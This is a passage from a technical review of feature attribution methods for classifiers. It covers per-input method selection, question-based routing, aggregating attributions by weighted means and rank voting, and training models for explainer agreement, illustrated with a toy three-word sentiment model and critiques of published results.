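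Zhou and Shah conclude that these tests largely dispel the worry, and they recommend the search to practitioners. The planted answers support a more modest conclusion. Beam search beat LIME when only one class had a planted sentence (0.92 against 0.84), a design that closely matches what the search optimizes, but it did worse when both classes had one (0.67 against 0.72). The two methods tied over all six experiments, so the search found no more of the words that determined the label than LIME did, despite its lead of 0.058 in comprehensiveness. Smaller gains in comprehensiveness from per-input selection might not lead to finding more of these words either.

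Hase and colleagues found an even larger advantage for direct search. Their method starts from ten random rationales, repeatedly proposes a small change to each, and keeps the change if it improves the score. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the method scored 72.8 points for comprehensiveness, compared with 52.0 for LIME and 55.8 for random search with the same budget.

They also showed that searches partly exploit the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. When they trained the model on masked texts as well as full ones, random search's comprehensiveness on BoolQ fell from 55.8 to 31.6, and its sufficiency on SNLI worsened from −1.5 to 15.4. An ordinary model can respond erratically to a text with many words missing, so it is easier to find a set of words whose removal pushes the probability to an extreme. Chrysostomou and Aletras used ordinary models, so some of their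 gains may have come from this too. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes RoBERTa on masked texts and then runs a beam search on it. Leave-one-out occasionally beats the search there, because a beam of limited width can miss the best ordering.

### Choosing the number of words

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, adapt $k$, the number of tokens in the rationale, to each input rather than the attribution method. They treat the scores along a sentence as a signal and select its peaks, which are the tokens that score higher than both neighbours and higher than the sentence's mean. The number of peaks is $k$, which can differ between methods as well as between inputs. Finding it requires no further model runs.

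In "The film is not bad", leave-one-out scores "not" at 0.76 and "bad" at 0.40, and the other words are assumed to score 0. Only "not" is a peak, because "bad" is next to a higher-scoring word. The rule is designed to avoid highlighting adjacent words that may belong to one signal, but here it highlights a negation without the word it negates.

Kamp and colleagues applied the rule to six methods on DistilBERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For two methods with rationales $T_a$ and $T_b$, their measure of agreement reduces to

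$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{|T_a \cup T_b|}\right)$$

which is 0.5 when the rationales share nothing and 1 when they are identical. The rule mainly helped gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the two methods that had agreed least with the others. For gradient times input, the improvement was 0.10 over a fixed $k$ of 1 but only 0.02 over a fixed $k$ of 4, the average number of words that human annotators had highlighted. Above 5, neither method improved.

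Even these gains were probably due to chance overlap. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, tested whether each method agreed more with the other methods than with a shuffled copy of its own scores. Gradient times input agreed with the other methods at between 0.56 and 0.60, and with its shuffled copy at 0.59. Integrated Gradients agreed with no other method more than with its shuffled copy. The rule had selected about seven words for each of these two methods, compared with four or five for most of the others, and longer lists overlap more by chance. Replacing the mean of all scores with the mean of the positive scores cut the two methods' rationales to about 3.5 words, and every method then agreed more with the others than with its own shuffled scores.

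This fixes how the rule measures agreement, but agreement is still a poor test of faithfulness. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's GPT-2 Small experiments, the attribution methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but agreed poorly with the effects of removing or amplifying the model's internal features.

### Later selection methods and large language models

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, use ten measures to try to avoid depending on any single one. For each training input, they run a set of attribution methods, discard near-duplicate explanations, and keep only those that reach a threshold on all ten measures. They then train a separate network to produce explanations like the ones they kept and to optimize the correlation between its scores and the effects of removing tokens. Once trained, this network explains a new input in a single pass.

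They justify the approach with a proof that one list of scores can be optimal on all ten measures. But the proof assumes that such a list exists, which implies that the sums of its scores rank every set of tokens by the effect of removing it. The three-word model has no such list. Removing "decent" alone has a larger effect than removing "superb" alone, so "decent" needs the higher score. However, removing "excellent" and "superb" has a larger effect than removing "excellent" and "decent", so "superb" needs the higher score.

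Guo and colleagues report that their network had the best average rank across the ten measures on all 12 tasks, but they also used these measures to filter the training data, so the evaluation is circular in the same way as before. The comparison is also lenient, because LIME and KernelSHAP had only ten samples each. On a transformer trained on AG News, the new network tied with occlusion at an average rank of 2.7. Another baseline, which according to the listed settings also alters one token at a time, had an average rank of 8.5 on the same task. This gap between two nearly identical methods suggests that the ranks depend heavily on details of the software. The text models were an LSTM and a basic transformer.

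*Selective Explanations* (2024) chooses how much computation to use for each input, rather than which method, when explaining large language models used as text classifiers. A trained network first predicts the attribution scores with little computation. The program then identifies inputs for which this prediction is likely to be poor, runs the model more times to get a sampling-based estimate for them, and combines the two results. This improved the worst explanations in particular. The problem is much better defined than choosing between gradients and Shapley values, because both explainers estimate the same quantity and we can check which estimate is closer with a large enough computation.

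Other researchers working on large language models still look for one method that is better everywhere. In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) add bounded noise to each token's embedding and measure how robust the prediction is to it. They report better faithfulness than existing methods on six language models and three tasks. No published work appears to have tested Chrysostomou and Aletras's algorithm on text generated by a current large language model.

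### Routing by the user's question

The three-word model suggests selecting a method by what the user wants to know instead of by a score. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, develop this idea for explanation techniques in general. They describe a user's uncertainty as $\omega = (x, y, \varphi)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output and $\varphi$ is the gap in the user's understanding, including the reason for wanting to fill it. Only some techniques, the set $E^*(\omega)$, can resolve that uncertainty. The selection problem occurs when the technique $\hat e$ that the user picks is not one of them:

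$$\hat e \notin E^*(\omega)$$

They argue that people have questions in ordinary language, but most interfaces require them to pick a technique, and few users know which technique answers which question. Developers know the techniques but not the user's question.

They propose using a language model to match each question to a technique. The user types a question, the model classifies it, and a function call runs the technique that fits. They outline an example for medical images with four techniques and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the router. A user who wants a different outcome might receive a counterfactual, a small change to the input that would alter the prediction, while one who asks which region of a scan mattered might receive a heat map.

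Vlases and Morrison present an argument and a design but do not test either with users. They acknowledge that the typed question may not express what the user wants to know, and suggest that the router could ask for clarification. The weakest step in their argument is the claim that users choose unreliably. The evidence for it is indirect, and they list it as a subject for future research. They also do not measure whether the language model chooses any better than users do.

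*Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a working system with a narrower task, which is to check whether the explanation already on the screen can answer the user's question. A knowledge base records the purpose of each available method, so the system's language model does not have to infer it. If the explanation does not fit the question, the system shows the user why and runs a complementary method. Ordinary programs compute the scores, so the language model cannot make them up.

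These systems choose between broad kinds of explanation, but the same approach could choose between attribution methods if the knowledge base recorded what each one measures. The system could then use leave-one-out to answer a moderator's question about a single word. To answer whether any strong praise is necessary, it should skip attribution and run the model on the text with both "excellent" and "superb" removed.

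## Experiments that combine several methods

A program can merge several attributions for each input into a single list of scores instead of choosing one. The hope is that the methods' errors will cancel out, as they often do in an average of independent forecasts.

### Plain and variance-weighted means

Rieger and Hansen proposed two simple rules in 2019. One takes the plain mean of the scores that $K$ methods give to each feature. The other divides that mean by the spread of the scores, so that a feature loses credit if the methods disagree about it. If $\phi_i^{(e)}$ is the score of feature $i$ under method $e$, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the $K$ scores for that feature, then

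$$\phi_i^{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{e=1}^{K}\phi_i^{(e)}, \qquad \phi_i^{\text{var}} = \frac{\phi_i^{\text{mean}}}{\sigma_i + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

In the three-word model, leave-one-out gives "excellent", "superb" and "decent" the scores (0, 0, 0.3), and the Shapley values are (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). The plain mean is (0.25, 0.25, 0.3), which narrowly puts "decent" first. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the variance-weighted rule gives "excellent" and "superb" about 0.96 each and "decent" 30. The margin is this large only because the two methods agree about "decent". They disagree about the other two words because those words are redundant, so the rule penalizes features that interact.

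Methods produce scores on different scales, so a program usually has to rescale them before averaging. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a measure of whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people, combines SHAP and LIME to stabilise its explanations. It divides each list by the sum of its absolute scores and keeps the signs. Others take absolute values and divide by the largest, which discards disagreement about signs before averaging. In "The film is not bad", leave-one-out scores "bad" at 0.40 and its Shapley value is −0.03, but the absolute values make both methods appear to count the word as support for the verdict. Rescaling can also change the ranking. In the three-word model, giving the Shapley values a weight of 2/3 combines the raw scores to (0.33, 0.33, 0.30), with the strong words ahead. Dividing each list by its largest score before combining them gives (0.67,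 0.67, 0.73), with "decent" ahead.

### Computing the weights for each prediction

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, replace equal weights with weights that a program computes separately for each prediction. The weights $\omega_e$ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. To optimise for faithfulness, the program chooses the weights that minimise infidelity, the mean squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict and the change that occurs:

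$$\min_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\Big(I^{\top}\sum_e \omega_e\,\phi^{(e)} - \big(f(x) - f(x-I)\big)\Big)^2\Big], \qquad \omega_e \ge 0,\quad \sum_e \omega_e = 1$$

The combined scores are a weighted sum, so this error is a quadratic function of the weights. Any local minimum is also a global minimum, and a standard solver finds the best weights quickly.

The same approach works for other measures that square the difference between a linear function of the scores and a target. One of these is average sensitivity, which measures how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. A developer can optimise several such measures together, because a sum of quadratic functions is also quadratic. By default, Decker and colleagues minimise infidelity plus average sensitivity.

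For the three-word model, suppose that every subset of the words is equally likely to be removed, and let $w$ be the weight on the Shapley values. The combined scores are $(w/2, w/2, 0.3)$. The score for "decent" is always right, so only the strong words cause errors. Half of the subsets remove one strong word, which lowers the output by 0 when the scores predict $w/2$. A quarter remove both, which lowers it by 1 when the scores predict $w$. The infidelity is therefore

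$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{w}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-w)^2$$

and it is lowest at $w = 2/3$. The table compares the result with the other lists.

| List | Scores | Infidelity, every subset equally likely | Infidelity, single words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 0.3 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| Plain mean | 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 | 0.094 | 0.042 |
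| Combination with $w = 2/3$ | 0.33, 0.33, 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.074 |
| Direct least-squares fit | 0.375, 0.375, 0.175 | 0.078 | 0.099 |

If the evaluator removes only one word at a time, the best combination puts all its weight on leave-one-out, which then predicts every change exactly. If the evaluator removes each word independently with probability $p$, the best weight on the Shapley values is $2p/(1+p)$.

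| Probability of removing each word | Best weight on Shapley values | "excellent" and "superb", each | "decent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

The ranking reverses at a probability of 3/7, or about 43%. Optimising the weights therefore doesn't settle the disagreement between leave-one-out and Shapley values, because the result still depends on the choice of removals, much as LIME's result depends on the choice of kernel width.

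The last row of the first table shows the three scores that minimise infidelity, found by direct search without any attribution method. Their infidelity is lower than the combination's, but only because the search lowers the score for "decent" to 0.175, even though removing that word always lowers the output by exactly 0.3. Restricting the program to weighted averages of existing lists prevents this, because both lists give "decent" the right score.

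The restriction matters more for images. A typical input image has about 50,000 pixels, so fitting a score for each pixel directly would take a very large number of samples, while combining seven methods requires fitting only seven weights. An 18-word review needs 18 scores, which LIME and KernelSHAP already fit directly, so combining methods could help less for short texts.

### Two theorems about the combination

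Write $Q(\phi)$ for the value of such a measure, where lower is better. For infidelity, Decker and colleagues prove that the combined list $\phi^{\omega}$ satisfies

$$Q(\phi^{\omega}) = \sum_e \omega_e\, Q\big(\phi^{(e)}\big) - \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\sum_e \omega_e \big(I^{\top}(\phi^{(e)} - \phi^{\omega})\big)^2\Big]$$

The last term is never negative, so the combination's infidelity is never higher than the weighted average of its parts' infidelities. Suppose one method predicts that a removal will lower the output by 0.2, another predicts 0.6, and the true fall is 0.4. Each prediction has a squared error of 0.04, but their mean is exactly right. In the three-word model with $w = 2/3$, the weighted average of the two infidelities is 0.167. Subtracting the last term, 0.083, gives the combination an infidelity of 0.083.

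The theorem holds for any weights, including equal ones, but it compares the combination with the average of the methods, not the best one. The optimised weights also match or beat the best single method on the removals used to fit them, because the optimisation can put all the weight on that method. Per-input selection has the same kind of guarantee, so an improvement on the optimised measure is again little evidence that the explanations are better.

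Weights that fit a small sample of removals might do badly on others. A second theorem limits this loss. If a program estimates the weights from $m$ samples, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the combination's score exceeds the best achievable one by no more than

$$C\sqrt{\frac{4\log(16K/\delta)}{m}}$$

where $C$ depends on the sizes of the perturbations and errors. The limit shrinks as $m$ grows and barely rises with the number of methods. In practice it is very loose. The proof sets $C$ to at least five times the largest squared error that any of the methods can make. With seven methods, 50 samples and 95% confidence, the limit is then almost four times that largest error, although no combination can exceed the largest error at all. It takes more than about 770 samples before the theorem rules anything out, so the case for using 50 rests on experiments.

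### Results on images

Decker and colleagues ran those experiments on 500 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They fitted the weights for each image with 50 perturbations and tested them with 200 new ones. One experiment optimised robustness and another optimised faithfulness, each with seven attribution methods and five network architectures. In the faithfulness experiment, each perturbation blurred a random 20% of the image. The table gives the infidelity on the new perturbations.

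| Architecture | Best single method | Plain mean | Optimised for infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.604 | 2.661 | 2.390 |
| ResNet18 | 2.916 | 2.928 | 2.595 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.478 | 0.479 | 0.443 |
| DeiT (transformer) | 0.385 | 0.449 | 0.335 |
| SwinT (transformer) | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.335 |

The optimised weights lowered infidelity by 7% to 13% compared with the best single method, despite the loose theoretical limit. The plain mean never beat the best single method. On ResNet18, its infidelity was well below the seven methods' average of 3.19, consistent with the first theorem, but slightly higher than that of SmoothGrad and GradCAM. The variance-weighted rule did about as well as the plain mean. In the robustness experiment, the optimised weights reduced average sensitivity by 15% to 32% compared with the most stable single method.

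Decker and colleagues compared their combination with the single method that did best across all 500 images, but not with the best single method for each image. The gain could therefore come partly from selecting methods rather than combining them. They note that the program sometimes does select, giving zero weight to methods whose output looks degraded.

Results on measures that the program did not optimise are more informative. Weights fitted with blurring on ResNet18 also gave the lowest infidelity when the perturbation replaced pixels with zeros (2.82, against 3.14 for the best single method) or with the image's mean colour (2.78 against 3.10). These tests are close to the original one. A test that removes the highest-scored pixels and fills the gaps from neighbouring pixels gave a different result. The table shows the average fall in confidence over nine such tests, which removed between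 10% and 90% of the pixels.

| Method on ResNet18 | Average fall in confidence (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Optimised for robustness | 10.37 |
| Optimised for both | 10.25 |
| VarGrad (variance of gradients under noise) | 9.84 |
| Guided backpropagation (a modified gradient) | 9.77 |
| Plain mean | 9.57 |
| Optimised for infidelity | 9.50 |

On the removal test, the combination optimised for faithfulness did worse than two individual methods and the plain mean, while the one optimised only for robustness did best. Infidelity and removal tests can rank explanations differently, and here the 11% improvement in infidelity on ResNet18 did not carry over to finding the pixels whose removal matters most. The combination optimised for both measures beat every individual method, which supports Decker and colleagues' choice of it as the default.

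For most methods, the weights covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1 across the 500 images, and the favoured methods differed between architectures. Decker and colleagues interpret this as evidence that no single method can reliably explain every prediction. Some of the variation could be noise, because weight can shift between two methods with similar scores without changing the combined list much. A further experiment suggests that some of the variation is real. Decker and colleagues combined six versions of LIME, with different image segments and different limits on how many segments could receive a score. When the classified object filled less than 20% of the image, the program gave significantly more weight to the versions with few non-zero scores than when the object filled over 60%.

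Pooling more than three methods brought little extra benefit. On 100 images, infidelity fell from 2.69 with two methods to 2.46 with three and 2.43 with five, and then stopped falling. Mixing gradient-based and perturbation-based methods gave an infidelity of 2.76, compared with 2.82 for gradient-based methods alone and 2.92 for perturbation-based methods alone. The mixed pool had six methods instead of three, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from mixing the two types.

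Computing time depends mainly on the measure. On ResNet18, computing the weights took 0.75 seconds per image for infidelity and 7.5 seconds for robustness. Robustness takes longer because the program has to rerun every attribution method on each altered image. The time for both measures together reached 38.5 seconds on DenseNet121.

Decker and colleagues obtained similar improvements on four more image datasets, three of them medical, but did not test text. The same mathematics applies to tokens if words are deleted instead of regions blurred. However, deleting a word such as "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, whereas a photograph with a blurred patch usually still shows a recognisable scene.

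### Voting on ranks

Some researchers combine rankings instead of scores, which avoids the problem of methods scoring on different scales. In a Borda count, each method gives a feature points according to its position, and the totals determine the final order. In the three-word model, this produces a tie if words with equal scores share the average of their ranks. "Decent" ranks 1 under one method and 3 under the other, and each strong word ranks 2.5 and 1.5, so all three words average 2.

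Xu, Anguita and colleagues, in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, a paper from a 2026 conference, examine when voting works. The voting rules have guarantees if every method's ranking is a noisy copy of one true ranking. In the usual model of this noise, the probability of a ranking $\pi$ falls exponentially with its distance from the true ranking $\pi^*$:

$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto e^{-\gamma\, d(\pi, \pi^*)}$$

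The guarantees also require the methods' errors to be independent, which cannot be strictly true when the methods all explain the same model. Xu and colleagues tried to make the rankings more independent by training separate models on separate parts of the data, but found no meaningful difference.

One experiment compared plain averaging with four voting rules for combining ten attribution methods to find the 20 most important patches of each image. The filtered version kept only the top few methods, as many as were needed for the distances between rankings to fit the noise model. The table gives a fidelity score for ResNet-18, based on masking the chosen patches, and lower scores are better.

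| Rule | ImageNet, all methods | ImageNet, filtered | Skin images, all methods | Skin images, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | – | 0.52 | – |
| Plain averaging | 0.37 | – | 0.57 | – |
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Schulze method | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

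Plain averaging did worse than the best single method on both datasets. Voting with all ten methods did worse on ImageNet and gave mixed results on the skin images, while filtered voting beat the best single method throughout. On a related measure, which tracks whether masking changes the predicted class, filtered voting did better than the best single method on the skin images but worse on ImageNet, where the best single method scored 0.34 and the filtered ensembles scored 0.37 to 0.43 (lower is better).

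Fitting the noise model doesn't show that the methods are right. The true ranking is unknown, so Xu and colleagues measure distances from the ensemble's own ranking. Methods that make the same mistake would cluster around a wrong consensus and could pass the test. They acknowledge that there may not be a true ranking behind the explanations. They don't specify how they order the methods before keeping the top few. If they order them by fidelity, part of the improvement follows from using the same measure for filtering and testing.

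Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, combine the methods' feature rankings by a vote weighted by each method's quality. For each input, they score LIME, SHAP and the rule-based method Anchor on faithfulness, stability and complexity. A decision procedure converts the nine scores into one weight per method. The procedure they favour, TOPSIS, gives a method more weight the closer its scores are to the best observed on each measure and the further they are from the worst. Each method's vote for a feature is the inverse square of the rank it gives that feature, and they add up the weighted votes.

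Their stated aim is only that the combined ranking should not be the worst on any measure. The complexity measure can contribute little to this, because it depends only on which ranks appear in a list. Without ties, every ranking of $d$ features contains the ranks 1 to $d$ and gets the same value. The inverse squares also change the result for the three-word model. With equal weights on the two lists, they give "decent" 1.11 and each strong word 0.60, whereas the Borda count gave a tie.

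### Weighting methods by their agreement, with two tests on text

Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, give more weight to methods that agree with the others, and they judge agreement by looking at similar past cases. For two methods $a$ and $b$ and a new input, the procedure is:

1. Find the past cases whose explanations under method $a$ are closest to the new input's explanation under method $a$.
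2. Check how close the same cases are to the new input when method $b$ provides the explanations.
3. Average the closeness under method $b$, counting the nearest cases most. A value of 1 means that the two methods see the same cases as similar.

Each method's confidence is its average alignment with the whole pool, and the final list averages the methods' ranks, weighted by confidence. The alignment measure uses every feature, so it does not break down for inputs with hundreds of features, as the overlap between short lists can. Two methods may also align without ranking features alike if they group the cases the same way.

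Pirie and colleagues tested the combined list by using it to weight the features in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by its five most similar examples. They reasoned that good importance scores should help such a classifier. They used eight datasets and combined LIME, two versions of SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a method based on random forests. Two of the datasets, IMDb film reviews and a spam collection, were text. For these, each text had 500 features and the model was a small neural network.

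| Feature weights for each input | IMDb accuracy | Spam accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Plain average of ranks | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Average weighted by case alignment | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Best single method | 0.70 | 0.86 |

The weighted average matched or beat the plain average on seven of the eight datasets, all except spam. Compared with an unweighted classifier, which uses no explanation, it did better only on IMDb and a dataset of liver disorders, tied on three datasets and did worse on the other three. When Pirie and colleagues averaged the explanations over a whole dataset, weighting did no better than plain averaging.

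A more basic weakness is that the test measures whether the features help to predict the correct answer, and the neural network may not use those features. The weighting also assumes that agreement is a sign of quality, which Neely and colleagues dispute. If the pool includes two versions of SHAP, the Shapley-based explanation counts twice, and the agreement between the two versions raises the weight of both.

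### Learning from several methods at once

DeepFaith, the trained explainer by Guo and colleagues, discards near-duplicate explanations so that they aren't counted more than once. Its cutoff on each of the ten faithfulness measures is relative to the other explanations of the same input, so the best of a poor group can still pass. If several explanations of an input remain, the network trains on all of them, which pushes it towards a compromise between them.

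Training then has two phases. At first, the network mainly imitates the surviving explanations. Later, it mainly improves the correlation between its own scores and the effects of removing tokens. For a transformer trained on IMDb reviews, Guo and colleagues tested each phase alone:

| Training objective | Correlation with removal effects (higher is better) | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
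| Both | 0.495 | 0.189 |
| Imitation only | 0.358 | 0.192 |
| Removal effects only | 0.235 | 0.708 |

A network trained only to imitate the filtered explanations came close to a good deletion score but did not reach a high correlation. A network trained only to optimise removal effects did worst on both, apparently because it had trouble learning without examples to start from. In this design, the existing methods provide a starting point, and the measure determines much of the final result.

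On IMDb, the network had the best average rank over the ten measures. For the transformer, its average rank was 2.1, and occlusion was next at 3.6. However, the same measures had been used to filter the network's training data. The network's practical advantage is speed. For a transformer trained on AG News, one explanation took 0.4 milliseconds, against 26 for occlusion and 112 for LIME. The network is fast because it explains a new text without running the model, but a developer who changes the model has to train the network again.

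Another approach combines different signals within one method instead of merging finished lists. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) combines attention weights, gradients and Shapley values in one calculation and tests several versions on SST-2, IMDb and AG News. The version that used the classification token performed about as well as SHAP, the strongest existing method, and clearly better than methods based on attention alone.

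### Mixed questions and shared errors

If two methods measure different things, their average may measure neither. In the three-word model, removing "excellent" has no effect, but removing both strong words lowers the output by 1. Leave-one-out correctly predicts the effect of removing the single word, and the Shapley values correctly predict the effect of removing the pair. The combination with the lowest infidelity predicts drops of 0.33 and 0.67, so it is wrong in both cases. It also hides the difference between the two methods' scores, which is a clue that the words are redundant. Reporting the spread of the scores alongside their mean, instead of dividing the mean by the spread, would preserve that clue.

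Averaging also cannot remove an error that all the methods share. For example, any average of Integrated Gradients and Shapley values still gives "excellent" 0.5, although a small change to that feature has no effect. With fixed weights and a common baseline, an average of complete and linear methods is also complete and linear, so the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to it. Decker and colleagues concede that the combination can inherit a weakness that all the methods share, and they recommend a diverse pool. But diverse methods are also more likely to measure different things, which makes their average harder to interpret.

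The best reply Decker and colleagues could give is that the measure they optimise determines which question the combined scores answer. When the weights are fitted to infidelity, the combined scores are the best prediction the pooled methods can give of how a specified kind of removal changes the output. This gives them a definite meaning that plain averages, AGREE and unweighted votes lack. The reply works if the user cares about those removals, but a moderator who asks about deleting one word does not care how well the scores predict the effect of deleting a random half of the review.

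Averaging is better justified when the lists are noisy estimates of the same quantity. Averaging four runs of a Shapley estimate, each with 25 random word orderings, is equivalent to one run with 100 orderings, which almost never ranks a strong word below "decent". Repeated runs of LIME with different random samples are also noisy estimates of one quantity, as are SmoothGrad and C-LIME with the same noise. In the three-word model, leave-one-out and Shapley values are already exact, so averaging them removes no noise.

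## Experiments that change the model or the features so that methods agree

Combining scores doesn't change the model, so the interactions that make exact methods disagree remain. Other remedies keep the attribution methods but change what they explain. Some researchers retrain the model, while others keep the model and divide the data into regions or merge features into groups.

### Adding agreement to the training objective

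Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, reward a network during training if two attribution methods agree about its predictions. They call this PEAR, for Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization. If $\phi^{(1)}$ and $\phi^{(2)}$ are the two methods' scores for an input, training minimises

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\Big[\mu\, s\big(\phi^{(1)},\phi^{(2)}\big) + (1-\mu)\, p\big(\phi^{(1)},\phi^{(2)}\big)\Big]$$

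where $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the usual classification loss, $p$ is Pearson's correlation and $s$ is Spearman's. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much agreement counts, and $\mu$ divides that weight between the two correlations. (The paper prints a plus sign before the bracket, which would reward disagreement. The minus sign matches its description of the method.)

They compute Spearman's correlation on the absolute values of the scores. In one of their examples, two lists have a Spearman correlation of 1 but a Pearson correlation of −0.83. Most of their experiments use $\mu = 0.75$, which puts three quarters of the reward's weight on the Spearman term, even though it doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

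The training loss must be differentiable, so Schwarzschild and colleagues chose two gradient-based methods, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, and replaced exact ranks with a smooth approximation. They trained small networks on three tabular datasets with six or seven features and two classes. On California Housing with $\lambda = 0.5$, the share of feature pairs that the two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96% on new data. Agreement also rose between methods that the loss did not include, such as SmoothGrad and LIME, where it went from 56% to 79%.

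The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of networks trained with $\mu = 0.75$.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.25$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 77.9 |
| California Housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

Schwarzschild and colleagues accept lower accuracy as long as the network still beats logistic regression, which needs no attribution method. All the networks in the table do. But with $\lambda = 0.5$ and only Pearson's correlation in the reward, accuracy on California Housing was 80.3%, below logistic regression. Even with $\mu = 0.75$, the network lost about half of its 3.3-point lead on that dataset.

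### Checks for linearity and for useless explanations

A network could satisfy the agreement term by becoming nearly linear, because its gradient would then be nearly constant along the path that Integrated Gradients follows. To test whether this happened, Schwarzschild and colleagues drew planes through three random data points, fitted a linear regression to the network's output on each plane and measured the error. The error fell as $\lambda$ rose, so training for agreement made the networks more linear.

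They then tested whether any push towards linearity would have the same effect. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, lowered the error by a similar amount but hardly improved agreement. They conclude that linearity alone is not enough. This test has two weaknesses. The error also falls if the network's outputs shrink, which weight decay can cause, and some methods, such as the plain gradient and gradient times input, disagree even on a perfectly linear model.

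The methods might also agree on meaningless scores. To test this, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often at least one random feature ranked in a method's top five. If the scores were random, this would happen for over 98% of inputs. The table gives the percentage without and with agreement training at $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Method | Bank Marketing | California Housing | Electricity |
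|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.4 → 25.1 | 22.6 → 21.2 | 11.8 → 9.1 |
| SHAP | 17.1 → 12.0 | 8.7 → 20.4 | 16.0 → 9.5 |
| Plain gradient | 1.1 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 4.0 → 1.7 |
| Gradient times input | 43.2 → 34.9 | 24.8 → 25.9 | 15.8 → 8.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 1.4 | 0.9 → 0.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 43.1 → 0.1 | 0.3 → 0.9 | 6.8 → 3.1 |

Schwarzschild and colleagues see no systematic increase and conclude that the training does not corrupt the explanations. That conclusion is fair for Bank Marketing and Electricity. On California Housing, the figure rose for five of the six methods and more than doubled for SHAP, so agreement improved but most explanations got slightly worse at ignoring noise. The test also does not measure whether the methods rank the real features correctly. The researchers say that agreement does not make a model more interpretable, and they treat it as a setting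 that a developer can adjust.

### Keeping each word's vector distinct

Jukić and colleagues also retrain models, but their penalties do not involve any attribution method. They suspected that methods disagree because a network mixes information between words until the vectors at different positions look alike. They therefore used two penalties from earlier work on making attention more faithful: conicity, which came from other researchers, and tying, which Tutek and Šnajder had proposed themselves in 2020. Let $h_i$ be the network's internal vector at position $i$, $\bar h$ the average of these vectors over the text, and $x_i$ the word's embedding. Then

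$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(h_i, \bar h), \qquad \text{tying} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert h_i - x_i\rVert^2$$

Conicity is high when all the vectors point in nearly the same direction, so penalising it spreads them out. The tying penalty keeps each vector close to the embedding of its own word. The training loss is the classification loss plus a weight times one of these penalties.

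The table shows the average Pearson correlation between DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and their two SHAP variants.

| Dataset | BiLSTM, no penalty | BiLSTM, conicity | BiLSTM, tying | DistilBERT, no penalty | DistilBERT, conicity | DistilBERT, tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| SST-2 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| TREC | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
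| IMDb | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Tying improved agreement in all eight cases, and conicity improved it in five. Conicity had no effect for DistilBERT on SST-2 and TREC, where Jukić and colleagues had used the smallest weight they tried. Tying also improved agreement on the easy inputs, where the methods had agreed least, and raised their correlation on SST-2 from 0.24 to 0.57.

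To limit the loss in classifier performance, they chose the strongest penalty that kept the F1 score on validation data within 3 points of the original. On test data, no model lost more than 3 points, and DistilBERT with tying gained 2 on IMDb. However, the average validation scores they report fall by up to 5 points, so the limit was looser in practice than 3 points.

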